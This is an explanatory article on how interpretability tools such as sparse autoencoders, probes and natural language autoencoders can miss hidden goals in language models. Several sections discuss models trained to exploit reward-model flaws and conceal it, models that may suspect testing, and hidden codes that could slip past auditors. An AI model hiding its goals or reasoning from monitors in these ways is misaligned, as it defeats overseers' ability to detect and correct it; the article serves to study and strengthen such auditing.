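The reply reflects a broader position that explanations are tools and don't have to be unique. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe different underlying quantities but make identical predictions, and nobody considers bridges less safe because both formulations exist. If two circuits predict a model's behaviour equally well, it may not matter which one a developer uses.

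Some safety claims don't depend on identifying the real mechanism. Suppose a developer claims that adding a certain vector to the activations makes an assistant refuse more requests for malware. The developer needs to measure refusals on realistic requests, with and without the vector, and check that the assistant hasn't become worse at other things. The claim could be true even if the vector acts through a dormant pathway. Similarly, an alarm with known error rates can be used without knowing why it works.

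But the position does little to support claims about how the model normally works. "The model refused because it recognised the request as dangerous" may be false even if the direction behind the claim predicts refusals and can be used to cause them. Nor does the position support the claim that deleting a circuit has removed a capability, since that depends on there being no other pathway. Claims about untested conditions may also be wrong, because two explanations of a network may agree only on the inputs and interventions that someone has tried, unlike the two formulations of mechanics, which agree in every case. OR and XOR, for example, fit the same three observations but give opposite answers on the fourth. Even the claim about the refusal vector could fail if users phrase their requests in ways that the developer never tested.

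*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers who can't single out one explanation report the whole set that fits. A developer can then limit the safety case to claims that hold under every explanation in the set. If a team had run only the first test on the four-gate network, it could say that $P$ and $Q$ together are enough to compute XOR, because every explanation that passed is compatible with that, but it could not say that the network needs them.

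## What does it show when a method finds nothing?

Researchers can show that a model contains a mechanism by finding it once and ruling out errors that could have produced the finding, but to show that a model has no hidden goal, they have to rule out every form the goal could take, anywhere in the model, on any input that might bring it out. *Reasons for my pessimism about mechanistic interpretability*, an online post, describes this as the difference between "exists" and "all". For example, researchers can point to a horse feature that is active on a statement about horses, but they don't yet have a reliable way to tell, for any statement, whether it is about horses. A claim of absence needs a test like that.

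One reply to the post was that neural networks are too complex for any method to give guarantees, so safety plans shouldn't depend on guarantees. Another compared interpretability with medicine, where regulators approve drugs without waiting 20 years to see whether patients suddenly die. Both replies are reasonable, but regulators still want to know which side effects a trial was large enough to detect, and the equivalent for an interpretability method is its miss rate.

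### Concepts that an SAE leaves out

If a team searches an SAE's features for deception and finds none, the SAE may never have learned the feature. In the more realistic of the artificial datasets that Korznikov and colleagues built, the most common features appeared in about one activation in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. The SAEs recovered almost only the most frequent features. This follows from the training objective, because a feature that appears once in 300,000 activations hardly affects the average reconstruction error, and fitting common features better reduces that error more. A backdoor with an unusual trigger could easily be that rare in the text used to train an SAE.

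An SAE can also learn a feature that has gaps. *A is for Absorption* (2024) describes a feature that seems to respond to words beginning with S but stays off for "short", which has its own feature. The sparsity penalty encourages such gaps. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular directions of length 1, and the activation for "short" contains both at strength 1. Two separate features reconstruct it with strengths that add up to 2. One feature pointing along the sum of the two directions does so with a strength of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. Absorbing the S direction into the "short" feature therefore lowers the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

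The researchers found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. They point out that this matters for anyone who wants a feature to track all deceptive behaviour. A deception feature could respond to most lies but stay off for one particular kind, and nobody could tell this from its label.

Other gaps appear only on new kinds of text. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a feature that identified English sentences containing "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99. When they translated the sentences into French, the feature didn't respond to the French phrase at all, and the AUROC fell to 0.64, where 0.5 is guessing.

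### SAEs against simple probes

The "living room" feature came from a much larger comparison of SAE probes with other methods. Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no property to predict from the activations of Gemma-2-9B. For each SAE probe, they picked up to 128 features that differed most between the two classes and fitted a simple classifier to them. The other methods used the activations directly.

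To test whether SAEs would help in practice, the researchers chose the method with the best validation score for each dataset and measured it on separate test data, both with and without SAE probes among the options. With plenty of balanced data, SAE probes were chosen for 14 of the 113 datasets, but including them slightly lowered average test performance. They also didn't help when data were scarce or one class was rare, and they often did worse than ordinary probes on shifted data such as the French sentences. Overall, SAE probes beat the other methods on 2.2% of the datasets.

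An earlier study by Anthropic found a small advantage for SAE probes that used the whole text instead of the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 datasets, the SAE win rate rose to 19.6%, but the competing probes still used only the last token. When the competing probes also used the whole text, the SAE win rate dropped to 8.7%.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a similar test on a problem closer to safety, detecting requests with harmful intent. They trained on some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) and tested on different datasets with new jailbreaks. An ordinary linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.999 on the new data. Single SAE features couldn't fit the training data well. Combinations of about 20 features could, but did clearly worse than the linear probe on the new jailbreaks.

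Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect list of the model's concepts might help probing only a little, so performing worse than a linear probe doesn't prove that an SAE has missed anything. This objection doesn't apply to one of the DeepMind results, for which Smith and colleagues trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions instead of on the original activations. On familiar data the AUROC fell by only 0.002, but on the new data it fell by 0.048, or 0.039 after they fine-tuned the SAE on chat data. The SAE had discarded information about harmful intent, and a team that tested it only on familiar data would hardly have noticed.

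Smith and colleagues suggest that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of the model's concepts, or that the SAE may lack some of the relevant directions or have learned them badly. Better training might fix the SAE, but it wouldn't help if the model has no compact concept of harmful intent. Whichever explanation is right, someone who searched the features for a clear marker of harmful intent could have missed information that was plainly in the activations. This is a serious problem for claims that something is absent from a model, because the main attraction of SAEs is that they might reveal dangers nobody thought to label.

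The DeepMind team shifted away from basic SAE research after these and other negative results, though it kept SAEs as a tool. They had been useful for finding unexpected problems. For example, one feature that separated harmful from harmless prompts turned out to respond to question marks, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. The team fixed the data, which probably improved the linear probe as well. A method can be good at finding such problems and still provide little evidence that none remain.

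Newer SAEs haven't closed the gap. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) reports a design that beats earlier SAEs on a standard benchmark, but only marginally on Kantamneni's 113 datasets. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses artificial data with known features and scores methods by F1, which is high only if a detector finds most cases and raises few false alarms. Linear probes averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features, while the best SAE reached about 0.88.

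### What linear methods cannot read

According to *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026), a linear probe can work perfectly on its training data but fail on new combinations of the same concepts when the model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions.

Suppose a model stores three concepts in two numbers: A as the direction $(1, 0)$, B as $(-1, 1)$ and C as $(-1, -1)$. If the training texts contain only one concept each, a probe can detect A by checking whether the first number is positive. Now consider some pairs:

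- A at strength 2 and B at strength 3 give $(-1, 3)$.
- A at strength 2 and C at strength 3 give $(-1, -3)$.
- B and C at strength 0.5 each, without A, give $(-1, 0)$.

The last activation lies halfway between the other two. A linear score at a midpoint is the average of the scores at the two ends, so any linear probe that detects A in the first two cases will also give a false positive in the third, where A is absent. But if strengths can't be negative and at most two concepts are active, only one combination fits each activation, so the information isn't lost. Sparse coding searches for that combination separately for each activation, whereas an SAE uses a fixed encoder. In a toy example from the paper, even SAEs trained with the right answers failed on new combinations, while sparse coding recovered every concept.

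Sparse coding still needs the right directions to search with and still assumes that each concept is a direction. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* finds that part of the error SAEs leave is nonlinear. Replacing the encoder with a search at run time reduced this part only very slightly, which suggests that better search alone won't recover everything an SAE misses. A nonlinear probe might recover more of it, but its flexibility also makes false positives more likely.

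### Backup pathways

Researchers can also find the right component, switch it off, and wrongly conclude that it does nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* attributes some failed ablations to the "hydra effect", McGrath and colleagues' (2023) name for how redundant pathways compensate for a removed part of a network.

Suppose a model writes vulnerable code whenever an internal score exceeds 3. Normally component A adds 4 to the score and component B adds nothing. When a researcher ablates A, B starts adding 3.5. The score falls by only 0.5, an eighth of A's normal contribution, so the model still writes vulnerable code. Ablating B alone has no effect. Tested one at a time, both components look irrelevant, although ablating them together would stop the behaviour. Recordings of normal runs wouldn't reveal the backup either, because B is inactive in them.

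Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical, since a model with 1,000 components has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples. It takes less compute to watch the remaining components during each ablation, and B's jump from 0 to 3.5 would reveal the backup. Without a check like this, an ablation with no effect is evidence only that the behaviour doesn't depend on that component alone.

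### Probes that go out of date

A probe can miss what it once detected if the model is trained further. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) fitted probes to small language models and then continued training the models. Within 1,500 steps, the probes' performance had fallen to near chance in all three runs.

The information was still there. To recover it, Dingeto collected about 7,000 pairs of corresponding activations and fitted an affine map between them:

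$$h_{\text{old}} \approx A\,h_{\text{new}} + b$$

This requires no labels, because the pairs only have to match. With the map, the old probes regained their original performance in all nine cases, including transfers between separately trained models. A pure rotation recovered only about half of the lost performance, so training had also stretched or mixed some directions.

An out-of-date probe gives no warning that it has stopped working. Suppose a probe raises an alarm when the first number in an activation exceeds 1, and further training moves the signal to the second number. The first number now stays near 0 on every text, so the probe never fires. Someone watching the alarms can't tell this model from a safe one.

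*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) reports the same problem in models that Dingeto describes as having 2 billion and 7 billion parameters. Quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision, left most probes intact. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which adapts a model by training relatively few weights, often made them unreliable, and some probes degraded much more than others. The paper recommends that developers recheck their probes whenever they change a model's weights, and use labels to retrain only the probes that realignment can't repair.

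Realignment can't restore information that training has removed. Dingeto also trained models to move their activations towards reconstructions of those activations, and even newly fitted probes lost accuracy on these models. When an old probe fails, fitting a new one is therefore a useful test. If the new probe works, the representation has drifted. If it fails too, the information is gone or has taken a form that the probe can't read, and these two possibilities have very different implications for safety.

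### What a clean result is worth

The effect of all these misses on a safety claim is easy to calculate once someone supplies the error rates. The numbers here are purely illustrative. Let $p$ be the probability, before the scan, that a model has a hidden goal. Let $s$ be the method's sensitivity, the chance that it raises an alarm if there is a hidden goal, and $f$ the chance of an alarm if there isn't one. After a clean result, the probability of a hidden goal is

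$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{clean}) = \frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s) + (1-p)(1-f)}$$

If $p = 10\%$, $s = 80\%$ and $f = 5\%$, then 100 of every 1,000 models have a hidden goal, and the method misses 20 of them. Of the other 900, 855 pass without a false alarm. So 20 of the 875 models that pass, or 2.3%, have a hidden goal. If the sensitivity on real models is only 30%, the method misses 70, and the probability of a hidden goal after a clean result rises to 7.6%.

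A sensitivity of 30% isn't especially pessimistic. In a small artificial setting, Dingeto built a detector for false statements in machine-written explanations of activations. It compared each statement with what a probe read from the same activation, and flagged clear contradictions. Every flag was correct, but on the ordinary model it caught only 27 of 733 false statements about content that the activation could have held. A hidden-goal detector with those error rates would barely change anyone's mind:

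| Detector | Sensitivity | False alarms | Probability of a hidden goal after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| As measured by its developers | 80% | 5% | 2.3% |
| The same detector on real models | 30% | 5% | 7.6% |
| Error rates of Dingeto's detector | 3.7% | 0% | 9.7% |
| Alarms at random | 5% | 5% | 10% |

Dingeto's detector did have one feature worth copying. It recorded a statement as unchecked when its probe wasn't confident enough to judge it, which happened for 63% of these statements. Counting such statements as clean would make the scan look far more thorough than it was.

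Nobody knows the right value of $p$ for a real model, and readers of a safety case will disagree about it. But whatever the value of $p$, a clean result multiplies the odds of a hidden goal by $(1-s)/(1-f)$. In the example, this factor is 0.21 at 80% sensitivity and 0.74 at 30%. A developer can report the factor, and readers can apply it to their own estimates of $p$.

Running a second method helps only if it misses different things. Two methods with 80% sensitivity and independent errors would reduce the 10% to 0.5%. If both look for linear directions, both could miss a goal stored in another form, and the second clean result might add almost no evidence.

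### From planted flaws to natural ones

To estimate sensitivity, a team needs models with known flaws, and one of the replies to the pessimistic post recommends building them. Suppose a method finds the planted flaw in all 20 of the model organisms a team tries. If its true miss rate is $m$, the chance of this happening is $(1-m)^{20}$, which falls to 5% when

$$m = 1 - 0.05^{1/20} \approx 0.14$$

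A perfect score on 20 model organisms is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 14%, at the usual 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% would take 299 model organisms without a miss.

Even this bound assumes that the 20 flaws are a random sample of the flaws the developer worries about. If a team made all 20 in the same way and changed only the secret goal, its tests are closer to one test repeated 20 times than to 20 separate tests.

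Methods are likely to be less sensitive to flaws that arise in ordinary training than to flaws that researchers plant. Researchers often plant a flaw by fine-tuning on a narrow dataset, which can leave an unusually strong trace, as it may have done in the sleeper agents that MacDiarmid and colleagues studied. A natural flaw would develop alongside everything else the model learned and might share features with harmless behaviour. Researchers also drop methods that fail on the available model organisms, so the methods that remain suit those organisms better than they suit flaws in general.

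Natural flaws could also be easier to find than planted ones. Someone who builds a model organism may deliberately hide the flaw behind a rare trigger, while a natural flaw might affect many outputs. But a developer can't assume that natural flaws will be easy to find, particularly when claiming that the model has no *hidden* goal.

The 2025 comparisons offer some indirect evidence, because nobody planted the concepts of harmful intent or "living room" in the models. A linear probe detected harmful intent almost perfectly, so a concept that arises naturally needn't be hard to detect. But the probe was trained on 4,046 labelled examples, and researchers can't label examples of a goal they don't know about. SAE features, which need no labels, did worse.

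A developer could test this more directly by taking a flaw that behavioural testing has already found in an ordinarily trained model, keeping it secret from the interpretability team, and seeing whether the team finds it. A team could also plant the same flaw by gentler and gentler methods, mixing it into a larger amount of ordinary training data each time, and measure how quickly sensitivity falls. Until it has results like these, a developer whose method scores 80% on model organisms should also report what a clean scan shows at lower sensitivities. In the illustrative case, the reported range should include 7.6% as well as 2.3%.

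## How does a model turn activations into readable explanations?

Probes need labelled examples, and SAE features need interpreting. Since 2023 researchers have tried to avoid both problems by having language models describe a network's activations. In a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Anthropic announced in May 2026, an explanation scores well if a second model can rebuild the activation from it. This removes the need for labelled activations, but it also means that training doesn't directly reward explanations for being true.

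### From neuron labels to activation oracles

In 2023 Bills and colleagues at OpenAI automated the labelling of individual neurons in GPT-2. A language model read passages that activated a neuron and wrote a label. Then a simulator, also a language model, used the label to predict how strongly the neuron would respond to each word of a text, and the label was scored on how closely these predictions matched the real responses. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) repeats a warning from Bills and colleagues that a label can score well by describing something that merely accompanies what the neuron responds to. If a neuron responds to legal language but all the test passages are contracts, the label "contracts" will score well on those passages but fail on a court judgment. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*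 applied automated labelling to SAE features and added five new ways of scoring the labels.

A label of this kind summarises a neuron or feature over many texts. To find out what a single activation contains, Pan and colleagues (*LatentQA*, 2024) trained a language model to answer questions about activations. Nobody had a dataset of activations with correct descriptions, so they made a substitute. They instructed a model to behave in a certain way, such as talking like a pirate, recorded its activations, and paired them with questions whose answers followed from the instruction.

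Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended this to about a million training examples. They added yes-or-no questions about texts, and a task in which the oracle receives activations from a few words and predicts the words before or after them. To give the oracle an activation $v$, they add it to the oracle's own first-layer activation $h$ at a placeholder token:

$$h' = h + \|h\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

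The scaling gives $v$ the same length as $h$, so the oracle can take vectors from different layers without further adjustment. Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracles had never trained on activations from fine-tuned models, but they named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method.

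*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that the oracles' answers were often too vague to be wrong, and that the oracles gave confident but made-up details when asked to be specific. Many apparent successes came from "text inversion", in which the oracle infers the nearby text and paraphrases it. *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports modest improvements from better training data. But someone still has to think of the right question, and the question itself is a hint. For example, if an auditor asks whether the target model thinks the user is Russian, the oracle can give a plausible answer without reading the activation.

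### The round trip

An NLA receives no question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build it from two modified copies of the target model, which they call the activation verbalizer and the activation reconstructor. The process has four steps:

1. Researchers run the target model on a text and copy the activation $h$ at one layer and one position. The layer is usually about two thirds of the way through the model. They rescale $h$ to length 1.
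2. They give the verbalizer a fixed prompt that asks it to describe a vector. At the place where the prompt should contain the vector, they replace a token's embedding with $h$ multiplied by a large constant.
3. The verbalizer writes an explanation $z$, typically four or five short passages. It never sees the original text.
4. The reconstructor reads $z$ inside another fixed prompt. Researchers take its activation $a$ at the last token and compute the rebuilt activation $\hat{h} = Wa + b$, where training sets the matrix $W$ and the vector $b$.

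The constant in the second step matters because the verbalizer's early layers are suited to word embeddings. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that a large vector passes through these layers almost unchanged and reaches later ones that can process it. As a rule of thumb, they set the constant to the 75th percentile of activation lengths at the chosen layer. The final map is needed because $a$ comes from a model that has just processed a description, while $h$ comes from a model that was processing the original text. Šekrst and Geld describe it as mapping one region of activation space to the other.

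The reconstructor needs only the layers up to the one that $h$ came from. In the released *NLA Models* collection, the verbalizer for the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3 has 71 billion parameters and the reconstructor has 47 billion.

In one demonstration, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The explanation of the model's activations at the line break described a humorous verse that would probably end with a rabbit, and the model's next line ended with "rabbit". The explanation also quoted lines that were not in the prompt.

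Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt proposed a similar design in 2023. Slava Chalnev independently built a smaller version, described in *Cycle consistent activation oracles*, that reads the middle layer of Qwen3-8B.

### Measuring the reconstruction

Training tries to minimise the average squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim AV(\cdot \mid h)}\left[\|h - AR(z)\|^2\right]$$

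Here $AV$ is the verbalizer and $AR$ the reconstructor, including its final map. The inner average is over the explanations that the verbalizer might write for the same activation, since it chooses its words partly at random. Researchers report the result as the FVE, the measure already used for SAEs:

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. Suppose there are only two activations, $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0.8, 0.6)$. Their average is $(0.7, 0.7)$, and each lies at a squared distance of $0.1^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.02$ from it. If the NLA rebuilds them as $(0.65, 0.75)$ and $(0.75, 0.65)$, each squared error is $0.05^2 + 0.05^2 = 0.005$, so the FVE is $1 - 0.005/0.02 = 0.75$.

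The rebuilt activations in this example are only halfway between the average and the right answer, but their FVE is 0.75 because FVE squares the errors. An FVE between 0.6 and 0.8 therefore means that the typical error is still 45–63% as large as if the NLA had always guessed the average. Cosine similarity, which Chalnev reports instead, can overstate an NLA's accuracy even more. In the example, always guessing the average would give a cosine similarity of 0.99 and an FVE of 0.

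The FVE also doesn't show which information is missing. Chalnev gave his target model arithmetic problems such as "4 * 7 =" and took the activation just before the answer. For problems with two-digit answers, a linear probe could read the answer's first digit from the activation every time, but only 52% of the explanations contained it. Some of these matches may be luck, because the explanations mostly mentioned the same few numbers whatever the problem.

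### Training the two halves

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first tried starting from plain copies of the target model. Training was unstable, because the verbalizer had never received an activation in place of a word and wrote nonsense. To give the models a warm start, they cut off ordinary texts at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 list the features a language model would probably use to predict what comes next. They then fine-tuned the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. The verbalizer therefore initially learned from Claude's guesses about what a model might be thinking. The warm start typically gave an FVE of 0.3–0.4.

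After the warm start, the two halves train together. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, with explanations as inputs and the original activations as targets. The verbalizer can't learn this way, because the reconstruction error doesn't pass back through a choice of words. It learns by reinforcement learning, with the reward

$$r(h, z) = -\|h - AR(z)\|^2$$

For the open models, the verbalizer writes several explanations of each activation, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. If four explanations lead to squared errors of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, the verbalizer becomes more likely to write the first and less likely to write the last. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained an NLA for 500 rounds, each with 256 activations and eight explanations per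 activation. The verbalizer wrote about a million explanations in this stage, and nobody had to supply a correct one.

The reward alone could push the verbalizer away from normal language, so training also includes a penalty. In simplified form, the verbalizer maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r(h,z)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(AV \,\|\, AV_0)$$

where $AV_0$ is the verbalizer as it was after the warm start. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero if the two versions give every next word the same probability, and it grows as they diverge. Bazzani and Mossing set $\beta$ to 0.01. Chalnev compared his verbalizer with the original language model instead.

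Each doubling of the number of training steps then raises the FVE by about the same amount. The NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 reached an FVE of 0.6–0.8.

### Why the text need not be true

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the reconstruction objective does not require an explanation to be readable or related in meaning to the activation. If the verbalizer writes "apple" for the first of the two activations above and "banana" for the second, the reconstructor can learn which word goes with which activation and rebuild both perfectly. The FVE is then 1, even if neither activation came from a text about fruit.

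In early runs without the warm start, some explanations turned into garbled text while the FVE kept rising. The penalty discourages garbled text but not fluent false statements. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) describes an NLA that began with deliberately false summaries and still reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for one that began with normal summaries.

Šekrst and Geld distinguish between identifying an activation and describing it. A library's shelf mark, for example, identifies a book without describing its plot. Chalnev's results show that explanations can be good at identifying activations and still get details wrong. When he rebuilt activations from their explanations and looked for the closest match among 1,000 originals, he found the right one 95.7% of the time. But for a story in which Alice gives away apples, one explanation described Sarah giving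 away marbles.

In practice, training does seem to add useful information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether a reader could recover known facts from the explanations, and scores on all five tests improved as the FVE rose. Some of the gains were small, such as an increase from 83% to 86% on a classification test for Opus 4.6. Bazzani and Mossing's NLA became better at revealing how the target model solved maths problems and when a passage of prose was written, but only for about the first 100 rounds of training. Both scores then declined while reconstruction continued to improve. One explanation they suggest is that the verbalizer was replacing facts an auditor would want with details that helped the reconstructor more. If so, a developer can't use a rising FVE as evidence that an NLA is becoming a better auditing tool.

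### What its developers expected to go wrong

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues name two failures one might expect from this objective. First, the two halves could develop a private code that no human reader can follow, a form of steganography. The researchers found little evidence of this in their tests, but they think enough training would probably produce it eventually. Second, the verbalizer could copy the text that the target model was reading.

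The team's own checks found that NLAs confabulate, making false claims about the input at a substantial rate. Because the verbalizer is itself a capable language model, it could draw conclusions that the activation doesn't contain, and researchers can't trace a claim back to a particular part of the activation. Some information, such as the trigger of a backdoor, may be present in a form that the model can't put into words. The results also depend on which layer the activation comes from, and NLAs require a lot of compute.

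### Copying the input

An explanation can succeed by copying the input text, because the reconstructor is built from the target model and will pass through nearly the same internal states if it reads the same text. Such an explanation would be accurate but useless, since an auditor can already read the input.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw explanations that quoted whole sentences from the input, but such quotations didn't dominate. They argue that full copying is impossible because an explanation has fewer than 500 tokens, while the training activations come from longer texts. The length limit does rule out copying a whole text, but an explanation still has room to copy the last few words, and an activation often depends mostly on those.

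Bazzani and Mossing measured how much a short quotation could contribute. A reconstructor trained on only the last 12 tokens of the text, with no explanation, reached an FVE of 0.64. Their standard NLA quoted only 2.8 consecutive tokens on average, so it wasn't relying on long quotations. A version that received activations from 12 consecutive positions quoted 11.2 and reached an FVE of about 0.8. Its scores on their other tests gave no sign that the copying did much harm. Even so, a developer who cites an FVE in the 0.6s should report how well a reconstructor does from the last few words alone, for the same reason that a probe needs a comparison with random networks.

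### Reading one layer

A standard NLA reads only the layer it was trained on, so it can miss information that appears at other layers. Researchers tested NLAs on a version of Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit known flaws in a reward model, the model that scores answers during training, and to conceal this. Explanations from a layer just before the midpoint mentioned reward-model bias. Those from a layer two thirds of the way through did not, although they often mentioned particular biases. The researchers chose the earlier layer because a previous study had found a feature for reward-model bias there. An auditor looking for an unknown goal won't have such a finding to guide the choice of layer, so if one layer's explanations don't mention a goal, that is only weak evidence that the goal is absent.

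Bazzani and Mossing gave the verbalizer activations from 28 layers at once but still rebuilt only one layer. In six models whose secret words were easier to read from early layers, this version recovered the words more often. It also detected more of the concepts they had artificially added at an early layer. Reading several layers therefore seems worthwhile, but training still doesn't reward the verbalizer for reporting information that doesn't help rebuild that one layer.

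### The cost of reading everything

Reinforcement learning for Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs (576 GPU-hours) and raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. Karvonen and colleagues trained an activation oracle for a model more than twice as large in 90 GPU-hours, on somewhat newer hardware.

Running an NLA is also slow because it writes a whole explanation for each activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that each explanation is about 500 tokens long, and that reading every position becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens of transcript. At that length, the NLA would have to write about five million tokens. Auditors therefore have to choose which positions to read, and they can miss things. In one safety test, Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it suspected a test, but the NLA detected this suspicion less often than a reader of the transcript did. The researchers had sampled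 only 50 positions from responses thousands of tokens long.

In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) generated 4.7 million explanations, covering every position in their transcripts, and checked which ones mentioned a known threat, such as a malicious instruction hidden in a document. They then trained a simple model to pick which positions to read based on the structure of the chat, such as whether a token belonged to the user's message or the assistant's reply. On three of four datasets, reading the 5% of positions it picked kept 95.8% of the success rate of reading them all. The open verbalizers write about 130 tokens per explanation, so explaining only 5% of a transcript with 2,000 positions would cut the output from 260,000 tokens to 13,000. But the model learned from examples of the threat, and each dataset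 put the threat in a fixed part of the conversation, so it may do much worse when an auditor doesn't know what to look for.

Another way to save money is to average the activations over a stretch of text and explain the average. Bazzani and Mossing found that this made secret words harder to recover, because the explanations mentioned them mainly at the start of the assistant's reply and averaging diluted the signal. When the target model had made up a fact, averaging helped because signs of the invention appeared throughout the invented passage, but it stopped helping once the averaged stretch was longer than that passage.

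## Can an explanation carry a hidden code?

Because the two halves of an NLA train together, they could develop a code in which some words give the reconstructor information that isn't part of their English meaning. An auditor would see a fluent explanation with a high FVE and wrongly assume that its plain meaning accounts for the score. Codes like this appeared in all five standard training runs of an experiment with very small models. Researchers have found little sign of them in large NLAs, but most of the tests they ran on those NLAs would miss the kind of code the small models developed.

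### How two models settle on a convention

The philosopher David Lewis analysed this problem in the 1960s with what he called signalling games. A sender sees the state of the world and chooses a signal, and a receiver who sees only the signal chooses an act. Both succeed if the act suits the state. In Lewis's example, from the story of Paul Revere, one lantern in a church tower means the soldiers are coming by land, and two mean by sea. The opposite convention would have worked just as well, because a signal means whatever the sender and receiver have settled on.

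*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) describes NLA training as a game of this type, in which the activation is the state, the explanation is the signal, and the rebuilt activation is the act. Suppose the verbalizer had to report which of 20 names appears in a text, and could use only those 20 names as signals. There are $20! \approx 2.4 \times 10^{18}$ ways to pair names with signals, and in only one of them does every name stand for itself. A reconstructor would do equally well with any of these pairings once it had learned it.

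The warm start gives English a large advantage over a hidden code, because both halves of the NLA begin by training on ordinary summaries. The penalty for moving away from the warm-started verbalizer also discourages a code. Suppose that verbalizer was equally likely to use either of two synonyms, and the new one always uses a particular synonym for a given activation. Each such choice adds $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ to the penalized divergence, so a longer code incurs a larger penalty. But the penalty depends only on how likely the words were under the warm-started verbalizer, not on whether they are true, so replacing one false word with another adds little to it if both were likely.

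An auditor is also a different receiver from the one in training. Denamganaï compares this with research on cooperative games, where artificial agents that train together often develop signals that fail with a new partner. In 2017 Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler found an early case of a hidden channel in CycleGAN, a pair of image-processing networks that had learned to turn aerial photographs into maps and the maps back into photographs. The rebuilt photographs contained details that the maps didn't seem to show, because the networks had learned to encode those details in the maps as faint patterns.

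### How much a fluent text can carry

Suppose an explanation has 40 places where either of two synonyms would do. The choice at each place can carry one bit, so together they carry 40 bits. That is enough to give a different label to each of

$$2^{40} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{12}$$

activations, or about a trillion. A reader would notice nothing, because the text reads naturally with either word in every place.

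This is an upper limit on how much information the synonyms could carry, and training is unlikely to get near it. A label helps only if the reconstructor has learned what it stands for. Bazzani and Mossing's standard NLA processed 128,000 activations during reinforcement learning. Seventeen such choices would be enough to give each activation its own label, but those labels would be useless on new text. A code that improves reconstruction on new text has to track properties that many activations share, such as the topic or the language.

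However, even a very small code could matter for safety, because a single bit is enough to encode whether a model suspects that it is being tested. If that bit were in the explanation's wording but not in its plain meaning, the reconstructor could use it and an auditor would miss it.

### Private codes, garbled text and concealment

Garbled text is the easiest of these problems to notice, because readers can see that they don't understand it. It appeared in some early runs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did without a warm start. The FVE kept rising in those runs, so the reconstructor was clearly getting information from text that no person could read.

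Writing quality still declined steadily in their later runs, but this doesn't necessarily mean that a code was starting to form. In informal experiments, the team removed a logarithmic transformation from the reward and got much better writing at the same FVE, although training converged more slowly. So at least part of the decline may come from details of the training setup.

When fluent text contains a private code, the reader gets no such warning. The code can develop without intent, because training reinforces any wording that helps the reconstructor. Dingeto counts a piece of wording as a private code when three measurable conditions hold: the reconstruction depends on it, it is false, and a reconstructor that didn't train with the verbalizer can't use it.

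Deliberate concealment would also require the model to represent the auditor as someone to deceive and to choose its words accordingly. None of the NLA experiments discussed here found this, but they weren't designed to look for it, and a model that conceals information on purpose might also behave differently under test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that a verbalizer may report honestly even when the target model would not, because the verbalizer's reward depends on encoding the activation as fully as possible. This is a reasonable argument that the information reaches the reconstructor, but a weaker one that it reaches a human reader, because the verbalizer would earn the same reward for using a code that the reconstructor could read and a person could not.

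### Rewriting the explanation

The most common test for a code is to have another model paraphrase the explanation, then give the paraphrase to the reconstructor. The reconstruction should hardly change if it depends on the plain meaning, but should get worse if it depends on particular words.

The idea comes from work on the reasoning that models write before they answer. Researchers worried that a model might hide some of its steps in its choice of words. In *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, Roger and Greenblatt (2023) tested paraphrasing as a defence. They built programs that hid a random string of bits in an answer, had a language model paraphrase the answer, and measured how much of the string a decoder could still recover. The programs could use language models, so they were probably better at hiding information than a model that happened to learn a code in training.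 Under the right conditions, no more than 3 bits of hidden information per kilobyte of text survived paraphrasing on average.

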